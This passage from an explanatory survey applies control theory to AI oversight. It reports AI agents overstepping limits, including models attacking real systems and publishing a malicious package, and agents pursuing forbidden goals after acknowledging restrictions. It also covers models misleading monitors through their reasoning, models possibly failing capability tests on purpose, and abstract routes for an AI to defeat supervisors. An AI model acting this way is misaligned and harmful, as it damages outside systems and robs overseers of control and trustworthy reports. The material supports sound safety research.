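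| Disturbance | Random order of examples, mistaken ratings | Random choice of tokens, misleading documents | Web pages, faulty tools, other people and programs |

In one common kind of training, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the predicted ratings. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which the language model is the controlled system and the algorithm is the controller. The feedback stops when training ends, because the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, so a fault that appears in use remains until the developers train the model again.

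The weights can be the input instead of the state. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) models a single pass through the layers, with the activations as the state, the layers as time steps, and the weights as the input that turns one layer's activations into the next layer's. Training then becomes the design of an open-loop controller, because the weights don't respond to the activations during the pass. So a claim that a language model is controllable means little unless it specifies what the controller can change.

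### Repeatable but not predictable

The random choice of tokens is the easiest disturbance to remove. The program can take the most probable token every time, or reuse a recorded list of random numbers, so that the same text produces the same answer. Rounding differences on busy servers can still occasionally change an answer, but engineers can eliminate those too.

This makes the model repeatable but not predictable. A developer who has the weights can find out how the model responds to a particular text by running it. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of just ten tokens, and nobody has a formula for identifying which of them lead to harmful answers. The main obstacle is not randomness, and the laws that Liu constructed so that every controller fails in many dimensions also contain no noise.

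Liu's theorem assumes that the controller learns about the law only from states the system has visited. A developer can test any text on a copy of a language model before anyone relies on it, so the theorem doesn't prove that language models are uncontrollable. This advantage shrinks when the model becomes an agent, because the developer can't run a copy of the world it acts in.

### Steering with prompts and activations

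In 2023 Aman Bhargava and colleagues treated prompts as control inputs in *What's the Magic Word?* They took passages from Wikipedia and searched for short prompts that would make a chosen token the most probable continuation. They found such a prompt, of ten tokens or fewer, at least 97 per cent of the time when the target was the token that actually came next, and at least 85 per cent of the time when it was one of the 75 most likely tokens. Some prompts made the least likely token the most likely one.

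These models were small by today's standards, and steering one token is much easier than steering a long task. Controllability can also be a risk, because a language model takes the same kind of input from everyone, so a malicious web page may be able to steer it as well as its developer can. In an aircraft, more controllability is usually better because only the pilot and the flight computer move the control surfaces.

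Developers can avoid this competition by changing the activations directly. Also in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues found directions in a model's activations that separated true statements from false ones. They pushed the activations along those directions while the model answered questions about common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers from a model called Alpaca rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. A stronger push made the answers less helpful. The push was the same whether or not an answer needed it, so this was open-loop control.

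*Position* objects that such methods change what a model is likely to do without making it obey someone who needs to intervene. Alpaca's results fit this objection, since a third of its answers were still not truthful.

### Filtering text as it appears

A control barrier function can supply the missing feedback. In 2024 Yuya Miyaoka and Masaki Inoue built a filter called *CBF-LLM*. A second model scores the text so far, and that score serves as the safety margin h. Before the program adds a token, the filter removes every candidate that would shrink the margin too much. If h is 0.8 and the filter lets it fall by at most half, the filter allows a token that lowers h to 0.5 but removes one that lowers it to 0.3.

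The filter has an advantage over similar filters in robotics, where noise can push the system into an unsafe state after the controller has acted. The text filter can calculate exactly what the text would become with each token, and the model samples only from the tokens the filter allows. If at least one token is acceptable at every step, the score never becomes negative.

However, the guarantee covers only the score, and the scoring model may be wrong about what is harmful. It also covers only the text. *Position* warns that such filters can fail when an agent works through many steps or uses tools, because each sentence may look harmless even when the whole plan is harmful.

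### Loops that contain a language model

Some engineers put a language model inside the controller of a physical system. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey designs in which the language model sets goals or parameters every few seconds or minutes, while an ordinary controller makes the fast corrections. They treat the language model's slow answers as delays, its failed calls as lost messages, and its plausible but false answers as disturbances, all of which are problems that control engineers already know.

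Du and Chan's argument for stability assumes that the model's choice rarely differs from the ideal one by more than a given amount, and that the resulting change in the input is at most a fixed multiple of that difference. If the ordinary loop turns bounded disturbances into bounded deviations, the combined system should do the same, apart from the rare large errors. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", because the engineer must still show that each design meets the assumptions.

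In the running example, suppose the language model chooses a target r, and the controller uses u = −1.5x + 0.5r, which moves the deviation x towards r. If the model's target is within 1 of the ideal target, 0, and w is at most 0.5 in size, a deviation that starts between −2 and 2 stays there.

If the language model instead chooses the gain k in u = −kx, an error in the gain changes the input by an amount that grows with the deviation, so the change has no fixed bound. Even a modest error can make the loop unstable, as a gain of 0.9 or 3.1 does. An engineer can restore the guarantee by adding a check that rejects any gain outside the range from 1.2 to 2.8 and keeps the previous one. The deviation then stays between −2.5 and 2.5 if it starts there, whatever gain the language model proposes.

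Engineers need to measure the probability of a large error by the language model only if the system runs without the check. If one call in 1,000 produces a large error and the system makes a call every minute, a large error occurs about every 17 hours on average. The rate may also rise in situations unlike those in which engineers measured it.

These designs work because the physical system has known equations, which the engineer uses to set the allowed range of gains. An agent that writes software or answers customers has no such equations. Even for physical systems, many designs lack formal stability proofs, and Du and Chan consider this the field's central open problem.

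### Perrier's case for control theory

In *Out of Control*, Elija Perrier argues that alignment research needs formal control theory because most of its results are observations about particular models and may not carry over to others. Researchers also know little about how safety measures affect one another. For instance, a badly designed training set can defeat a good output filter. Perrier proposes dividing an AI system into ten layers, from computer hardware through training and behaviour to social institutions. The controller at each layer would guarantee a property that the next layer could rely on.

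Perrier illustrates this with a linear model of two layers, training and behaviour:

x(t+1) = x(t) − u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = c·x(t) + v(t)

Here x is the list of weights, u is the update that training makes to them, and w is the noise from choosing training examples at random. The output y is a single safety score, such as the toxicity of the model's answers, and v is measurement noise. The numbers in c show how much each weight contributes to the score. Perrier assumes that c is known, that both kinds of noise follow bell curves, and that the weights are hidden while the model is in use. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the score, and a linear-quadratic regulator uses the estimate to choose the updates. Perrier concludes that the filter and regulator together achieve the lowest average penalty.

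But Perrier's equations for the filter generally have no solution if there is more than one weight. Suppose there are two weights and the score is their sum. The system is then not observable, because measurements reveal only the sum, not the difference between the weights. If each weight receives independent noise with variance 1, the variance of the difference grows by at least 2 at every step. After 100 steps, the two weights typically differ by about 14 or more, even if the score is on target. The filter's uncertainty about the weights therefore grows without limit, whereas Perrier's equations assume that it settles at a fixed level.

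Developers can solve this problem by reading the weights from a file, but they don't have c. Nobody knows how each of the billions of weights in a real model contributes to harmful behaviour, and the relationship isn't linear.

Perrier presents the equations only as a toy model and replies to critics that stochastic and robust control were designed for uncertain, complicated systems. But robust control requires an upper limit on how wrong the model is. Rohrs's adaptive controllers failed because their designers had ignored fast dynamics, and nobody has such a limit for what a linear model of a neural network leaves out. Perrier's more modest claim, that control theory can help engineers design safeguards and then test them by experiment, is easier to defend.

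### Testing whether agents yield

*Position* tests an agent experimentally on ControlBench, a benchmark of 900 risky tasks published in May 2026. The tasks fall into six categories, such as gathering information about internal systems or tampering with trusted software. Each task combines a goal with a restriction, and the agent fails if it makes real progress towards the forbidden result. The agent consisted of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, and the open-source framework OpenClaw. It could read files, run commands and browse the web from an isolated environment where the researchers had placed fake passwords. Another language model judged the full record of each run.

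The agent failed to yield in 63 per cent of the tasks. The failure rate fell only to 58 per cent with a fixed set of added safeguards, and to 59 per cent with a set updated using earlier failures. For tasks about gathering internal information, the rate was at least 90 per cent in every version. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then pursued the forbidden goal by another route.

These improvements are hard to interpret. With 900 tasks, a difference of five points is only about twice the standard error. The agents with safeguards also had ten minutes instead of fifteen. The results include no ordinary tasks, so they don't show whether the safeguards made the agents less useful.

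The results also don't mean that agents ignore 63 per cent of stop commands, because the tasks are disguised harmful requests and the restriction is sometimes only implied. One task, for example, asks the agent to act as a Linux specialist and inspect low-level system information to diagnose a fault. An agent that complies has failed to recognise a risk, not defied an order to stop. Neither set of safeguards included a stop signal that the agent couldn't get around, though an operator could have ended any run by shutting down its environment. ControlBench therefore mainly measures how well agents respect restrictions that aren't enforced.

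### How far a correction reaches

The classical guarantees assume a known law. With such a law for training, developers could predict how a set of examples would change a model's behaviour in situations the examples don't cover. Experiments suggest that developers still have to find this out by trial and error.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the example answers also gave ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

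In another set of examples, which looked much less like the test, a user faced a dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant had no decision of its own to make. Training on three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour to about 1 per cent, as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit, whereas near-copies could improve the test result without improving behaviour elsewhere. As in Perrier's equations, a good score was weak evidence about what it didn't measure.

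The rate also depended on the details of the examples. In one step, Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice experiment shows that a correction can affect behaviour much more broadly, but nobody could have calculated its effect in advance.

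Control doesn't always require an accurate law for how the system behaves. Integral action, for example, removes a constant error because the controller keeps adjusting its output until the error is gone. Developers can similarly keep adjusting a language model or agent to correct its errors, but only the errors that their tests reveal.

### Conditions outside the tests

A worst-case guarantee covers only a stated set of disturbances. In 2026 Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models met conditions that its tests had not included. In each case, a model in a cybersecurity exercise had to break into a fictional target to find hidden data. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

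The models attacked real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems.

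In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. In September, after a fuller analysis, it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. METR, an outside evaluator, is to investigate independently.

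Anthropic's tests before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The company has since added one, which extends the tested conditions but doesn't establish a limit on what an agent may meet in use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions without a configuration error, in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

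The research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the record of that run, it usually continued the attack. If the random choices had been fixed in advance, the good outcome would have been repeatable, and testers might have mistaken it for the model's normal behaviour.

Broader training might have made Mythos 5's reasoning less biased. Anthropic had prepared impossible training tasks in which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure, but did not use them to train the final version. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, Mythos 5 had a median score of 4, while a version trained on more tasks of this kind scored 2.

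In a simulated replica of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result doesn't establish what they would do in a real environment.

### Measuring the state

Developers can read every activation during a conversation, so in one sense they can measure a model's state perfectly. To judge whether the model is pursuing a harmful plan, however, they usually rely on its actions and written reasoning.

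A model's written reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it. When Anthropic gave the record of the Mythos 5 incident to one of its monitors, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. A Kalman filter can average out random measurement errors, but not an error that the controlled system keeps producing in the same direction.

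Lindsey worries that written reasoning will become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Monitors that inspect activations may help, but researchers first have to work out what the activations mean. In the Mythos 5 incident, the activations provided only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

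### Rules that need interpreting

The instructions in Anthropic's exercises didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, but treated the company as part of the exercise because it was reachable. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often, so a more precise specification would probably have helped.

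The agent still has to interpret a rule written in ordinary language. In a later simulated test, one model argued that publishing a package to a registry "isn't really 'attacking' the registry". A rule that the agent may connect only to addresses on an approved list leaves less to interpret. It also requires no definition of harm, and a firewall can enforce it without the agent's cooperation.

### Authority over an agent

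Every controller needs inputs strong enough to correct the system. A supervisor can give an agent instructions, but these work only if the agent follows them. The supervisor can also cut off the agent's network connection or power, or revoke its passwords. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended.

The strength of a safeguard also depends on what happens after it detects a problem. Anthropic replayed the first three incidents through a filter that checks each action before it takes effect. The filter would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, but the agent can continue after a block, and Mythos 5 often then tried something similar. The filter would have blocked only 7 per cent of the research model's actions, perhaps because the attack closely resembled an ordinary exercise.

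Another set of filters flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in each incident, and a single flag is enough to end a session. But these filters react to any hacking, so they would also have stopped the exercises the models were supposed to do.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. PyPI removed the malicious package in less than an hour, but by then systems had already installed it.

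## When the controlled system is more capable than its controller

The models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents attacked real systems, but Anthropic found that they had no goal beyond their assigned task. An AI that wanted to defeat its supervisors would be a different problem. Unlike wind, which pushes an aircraft off course without any aim, it would work out how the controller will respond and choose the disturbance that the controller handles worst.

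### Control as a game

Engineers who design for the worst case already treat disturbances as if an opponent chose them. The controller chooses inputs to keep the state in an acceptable region, and the opponent, who knows the controller's rule, chooses disturbances to drive the state out. If the controller can always keep the state in that region, its guarantee holds whether the disturbances are random or chosen by an opponent, however intelligent, as long as they stay within the assumed bounds.

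Suppose that in the running example the controller can push by at most 1 and the disturbance w is at most 0.4 in size. Starting from zero, the rule u = −2x keeps the deviation within 0.4. A deviation of 0.4 doubles to 0.8, the controller cancels all of it, and the next disturbance again leaves at most 0.4. Even an opponent that chooses the disturbance after reading the controller's program and seeing each input in advance cannot push the deviation past 0.4.

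Now let w reach 0.6, and suppose the opponent pushes by 0.6 in the same direction at every step. The first push leaves a deviation of 0.6, which doubles to 1.2. A full-strength correction reduces this to 0.2, and the second push raises it to 0.8. That doubles to 1.6, correction reduces it to 0.6, and the third push raises it to 1.2, past the point of no return at 1. The controller can't prevent this by pushing before the first disturbance, because the opponent can then push in the same direction as the controller.

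The dividing line is 0.5 because a push by the opponent can always leave a deviation as large as itself, and the controller must be able to cancel twice that deviation at the next step. It can do so only if the opponent's largest push is at most half its own.

Engineers find such lines in more complicated systems by working backwards. They start with the acceptable states, remove those from which the opponent can force an immediate exit, and repeat with those that remain. In the example, if the acceptable states run from −1 to 1 and pushes are at most 0.4, the range shrinks to ±0.8, ±0.7, ±0.65 and so on, but never below ±0.6. The controller can therefore keep a system that starts within ±0.6 in that range forever. If pushes can reach 0.6, the range shrinks to ±0.7, then ±0.55, and the third round removes all the remaining states.

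If the actuator has no limit, a controller can guarantee a bound on the ratio of the summed squared deviations to the summed squared pushes, an approach known as H-infinity control. With u = −2x and a start at zero, each deviation equals the previous push, so the ratio is exactly 1, and no controller can guarantee a lower one. An opponent ten times as strong then causes ten times the deviation, whereas with a limited actuator, raising the opponent's strength from 0.5 to 0.51 is enough to make the controller lose the system.

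### What intelligence adds

The opponent in this example only has to know which side of zero the system is on and push it farther from zero. That is enough to win above 0.5, while below 0.5 no opponent can win, however intelligent.

Still, aiming the pushes makes a large difference above the line. Suppose each push has size 0.6 and the controller uses u = −2x, cut off at ±1. If a coin toss decided the direction of each push, the deviation would first pass 1 after ten steps on average, and a later push might bring it back. The opponent can push the deviation past 1 in three steps and keep it from returning.

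Guarantees based on probability are the most vulnerable to an intelligent opponent. Suppose tests correctly show that a filter misses one in 1,000 of the harmful actions an AI might try. If the AI can test 1,000 variations on its own copy of the filter, and the misses are independent, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that gets through. The one-in-1,000 rate applies only to actions that were not selected for their ability to pass the filter.

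A worst-case guarantee has no such gap, because its proof already covers the action that the cleverest opponent would find. Greater capability can defeat it only by making one of its assumptions false. In the running example, an opponent limited to 0.4 could do this in several ways:

- It could find a way to push harder. At 0.6 it wins in three steps.
- It could make the system less stable. If it raises the growth factor from 2 to 3, the point of no return falls to 0.5, and pushes of 0.4 take the deviation to 0.4 and then 0.6.
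- It could delay the sensor by one step. The controller then has to choose its second input before it has seen the first push, and two pushes of 0.4 can take the deviation to 1.2.

The counterparts for an AI agent might be a stolen password, a change to the software that supervises it, and a slow or misleading report. The designers can also make the wrong assumption, as when a configuration error connected Anthropic's exercises to the internet.

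Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They conclude that the amount of supervision a system needs has an upper limit that depends on the system's scope, which its developers choose, and not on its capability. They measure the variety of behaviour that a supervisor must cover as log₂(1 + MS), where M is the number of possible tasks and S is the share of them that the system can handle. With 1,000 tasks, raising S from 0.5 to 1 adds only about one bit, from 9 to 10.

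The formula's weak point is M, because defining it requires someone to list the possible tasks in advance. An action that nobody thought of isn't in M, and a more capable system is more likely to find such an action. Li and Lu also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown by measurement that capability and controllability are independent.

### Training a stronger model with a weaker one

Researchers can't yet observe people supervising an AI that surpasses them at everything, so they use a weak model in place of the people. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a much larger model on a small model's answers, including its mistakes. They then measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the larger one recovered. For example, if the small model gets 60 per cent of questions right and the large one would get 90 per cent after training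 on correct answers, a large model that gets 75 per cent has recovered half the gap.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the training also rewarded it for confidently disagreeing with its supervisor. But it usually recovered only about 10 per cent when predicting which of two answers people would prefer.

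A weak supervisor can succeed here because the strong model has already learned most of what it needs in earlier training, and the supervisor's flawed answers mainly indicate which task to perform. Li and Lu call this "teaching" rather than "guarding", so they don't count it as an exception to Ashby's law. In teaching, the supervisor doesn't have to recognise every bad action, and the model isn't looking for actions that the supervisor would miss.

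Wenkai Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, gave strong models a reason to exploit their supervisor's ignorance by training the models towards two conflicting goals, such as being helpful and being harmless. The models sometimes behaved well on cases within the weak supervisor's knowledge and badly on cases outside it. This became more common as the capability gap grew, and adding a model of intermediate strength helped only a little.

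### Oversight as a contest

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) models supervision as a game between players of unequal ability. It rates them on the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points behind can expect to win about one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues model how a player's skill at a particular oversight game depends on its general ability. The skill stays flat while the player is too weak to understand the task, then rises, and levels off once the player has mastered it. In the running example, an opponent limited to pushes of 0.4 reaches the upper plateau almost immediately, as a supervisor should want.

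They studied four games: Mafia, a party game about finding hidden liars; Debate; Backdoor Code, which involves flaws planted in programs; and Wargames. They then estimated how often supervision would succeed in a chain, where a trusted model checks a stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. For a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates were 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent for Wargames. The rates fall further when the supervised system is stronger.

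Whether a chain of supervision helps depends on the rules of the game. If equally able players win equally often, direct supervision across a 400-point gap succeeds 9 per cent of the time. An intermediate model splits the gap into two 200-point steps. Each step succeeds 24 per cent of the time, but both must succeed, so the chain succeeds only 6 per cent of the time. If the rules give the supervisor an advantage worth 400 points, direct supervision succeeds 50 per cent of the time and a two-step chain 58 per cent, but a four-step chain only 52 per cent.

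Doubling the supervisor's advantage to 800 points would raise the success rate of direct supervision to 91 per cent, so changing the rules in the supervisor's favour can help much more than adding links. A supervisor might gain such an advantage by running suspicious code in isolation, inspecting the model's activations or taking more time than the model had.

A success rate for one game also isn't the probability of keeping control. If a harmful plan needs 20 steps and the supervisor has an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing each one, it will notice at least one of them 88 per cent of the time. If the plan needs only one step, the chance is 10 per cent. An AI that has learned what its supervisor overlooks could also choose all 20 steps to exploit that weakness, in which case the chances would no longer be independent.

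### AI supervisors

People can use AI to supervise AI, which lets them check far more actions and respond in more ways. By Ashby's law, they need that wider range of responses if the supervised systems produce many kinds of harm that must be handled differently. But the AI supervisors may share the faults of the systems they check.

Suppose each of three AI monitors misses 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 1 harmful action in 1,000. If they all miss the same actions, three monitors are no better than one. If only some misses are shared, so that 5 per cent of harmful actions get past every monitor of this type, adding monitors cannot bring the miss rate below 5 per cent. The rate will be higher still against an opponent that discovers those actions, because it will use them every time.

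*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that language models acting as judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Using monitors from different developers may therefore help less than it seems to.

A monitor might also cooperate with the model it is checking. *AI Control* (2023), by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, treats GPT-4 as an opponent that tries to slip backdoors into programs. One of its methods uses a second copy of GPT-4 as the monitor. To stop the copy from approving everything, the researchers mix in programs in which they have planted backdoors and check whether it approves those. This works only if the monitor can't tell the planted backdoors from the real ones, which may become harder to ensure as models improve.

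### Limiting the gap

People could limit how much more capable a system becomes, instead of finding better ways to supervise it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that AI companies do this together. Their reason, as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, is that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

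The limits OpenAI proposes on AI capability would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The proposal doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a commentary with the same title as the proposal, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

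Altman and Brockman support measuring capability by perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives it a quarter has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, called the loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 and wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits until they can understand and monitor AI well enough.

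Comparing companies by perplexity per token is hard because they divide text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models both give the right word a probability of one quarter. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 4. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, though it predicts the word no better. Measuring the loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this difference.

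### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He supports shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss doesn't measure the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, about 0.90, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A rule barring models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

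Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates the size of this loophole from open-weight models. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it is, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into the later stages.

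Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse without making their models weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that assigns no probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing it, but could still be highly capable. An auditor would easily notice this trick, but might not notice a subtler one without reading the training code and data.

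Finally, limiting only pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, because it would gain time and companies could improve the rules later. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the cap was in force. If a company then broke the agreement, or the limit were relaxed, it could use all those discoveries at once. The gap could grow very quickly just when the supervisors had become used to a slow pace.

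Perplexity also describes only the model, not its supervisors. In the running example, a controller that can push by 1 fails against a disturbance of 0.6, but one that can push by 1.2 does not. A safe limit on a model's capability likewise depends on what its supervisors can do, so measuring the model alone cannot determine it.

Kaplan wants to add three measures: overall capability after all training, how much AI speeds up AI research, and whether models can evade safety monitors. The last of these compares the controlled system with its controller. Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, because the most capable models may not be public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a related proposal that companies wait a set number of days before using their most advanced new models for AI research, which would give supervisors more time to find problems.

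A model that can evade monitors may also be able to recognise a test of that ability and deliberately fail it. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when people are testing them, so as the capability gap between model and controller widens, a low score may become weaker evidence that the model cannot evade monitors.

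## Arguments that advanced AI cannot be controlled

Better supervision or slower progress could narrow the gap between an AI and its supervisors. Some researchers argue that these measures would only postpone failure, because no method can control a sufficiently advanced AI. They don't all mean the same thing by "control", and much of what they assume has not been proved.

### Yampolskiy's case

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Yampolskiy points out that nobody has proved that people can control a superintelligence, and argues that they can't. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully verify and control a program that only plays noughts and crosses, but the argument is about the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. An earlier version of the argument appeared in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

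Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who asks it to stop:

- Explicit control: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Implicit control: the car stops at the first safe place.
- Aligned control: the car guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Delegated control: the car doesn't wait for a request. It drives to a gym because it has worked out that the passenger would benefit from exercise.

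The argument that none of these is good enough has five premises:

1. Explicit control fails for some orders. A logical paradox proves this.
2. Delegated control leaves the AI in charge. This is true by definition, but the further claim that people would then be unsafe is a conjecture.
3. Implicit and aligned control lie between these two extremes, so neither can guarantee both safety and control. This is a conjecture.
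4. No other arrangement does better. This is a conjecture too. Yampolskiy considers merging people with machines, but expects the slower human part to become a bottleneck and drop out.
5. When human survival is at stake, anything less than complete safety is inadequate. This is a value judgement.

The paradox is the order "Disobey!", which is impossible to obey. The proof is sound, and it shows that no machine can obey every sentence a person might say. It applies equally to a voice-operated lamp, so it has nothing to do with intelligence. A car with three buttons, for stop, go and slow down, never receives a paradoxical order, and a car that understands speech can reply that the order makes no sense and wait for another. In control theory, "Disobey!" is a specification that no behaviour satisfies, and the existence of such specifications doesn't prevent a controller from meeting others,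 such as keeping a car on the road.

Yampolskiy's main example of delegated control is a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that these improved people would not be us. They might even conclude that having children is wrong, and an AI that carried out their wishes would then end humanity. He also argues that a superintelligent adviser that shared our values would be of little use, while one with different values would have to impose them on us. But an adviser who shares someone's values can still be useful by knowing more, as a doctor who shares a patient's wish to recover is useful because the doctor knows medicine.

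The third premise holds only if more autonomy always means less safety. Yampolskiy's own example suggests otherwise, since a car that looks for a safe place to stop is both more autonomous and safer than one that brakes in the fast lane.

Yampolskiy adds that people are dangerous too, so an AI that obeys them may carry out malicious orders. This is a serious problem, but it comes from the people giving the orders and would remain even if machines obeyed perfectly.

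### Theorems from other fields

Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results and warnings from 13 fields, ranging from control theory to astronomy. If controlling AI requires solving a problem that a theorem shows is unsolvable, nobody can control AI. This reasoning is valid, but for each theorem someone has to show that controlling AI requires solving that problem.

Yampolskiy cites the facts from control theory that some systems are uncontrollable and some are unobservable, but controllability and observability have to be tested for each particular system. Yampolskiy also quotes Ashby's remark that a controller which detects disturbances only through errors can never be perfectly efficient. Integral action works this way, yet it brings the error from a constant wind to zero in the long run. Yampolskiy also infers from Conant and Ashby's theorem that people would have to model a superintelligence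 to control it, but by their definition even the rule u = −2x is a model.

A theorem about fairness is correct and relevant to AI, but it doesn't limit control. Suppose a program screens two groups of 100 people for a disease. In the first group 50 people have the disease, and in the second 20 do. In both groups the program flags 80 per cent of the sick and 20 per cent of the healthy. In the first group 40 of the 50 people flagged are sick, but in the second only 16 of 32 are. The theorem shows that an imperfect program can't equalise the share of sick people flagged, the share of healthy people flagged and the share of flagged people who are sick, unless the disease is equally common in both groups. The people who run the program must decide which of these rates to equalise, but they can still adjust it or switch it off.

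Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining votes can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions all at once, and Gustaf Arrhenius proved a similar result about ranking possible future populations. These theorems are obstacles for an AI that must rank all outcomes in a way everyone finds acceptable, but an AI that only has to avoid killing people doesn't need such a ranking.

The physicist David Wolpert proved that, under a precise definition of control, no two distinguishable devices can control each other. His proof leaves open whether people can control an AI that doesn't control them.

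One objection to Yampolskiy's use of Rice's theorem is that developers can design an AI to be safe, so they never have to judge an arbitrary program. Yampolskiy agrees in theory, but doubts that this will happen in practice. A leading machine learning conference may attract 10,000 people, and its safety workshop about 100. He therefore puts the chance that safety-minded researchers will build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI about as capable as people across most tasks) at about 1 per cent, or at most 9 per cent if they are ten times as productive as their colleagues. If other researchers build it first, people would have to deal with an arbitrary AI.

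This relies on a forecast from attendance figures instead of the theorem, and it uses the word "arbitrary" too loosely. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking a particular program, even if its developers never thought about safety.

### How much control is enough

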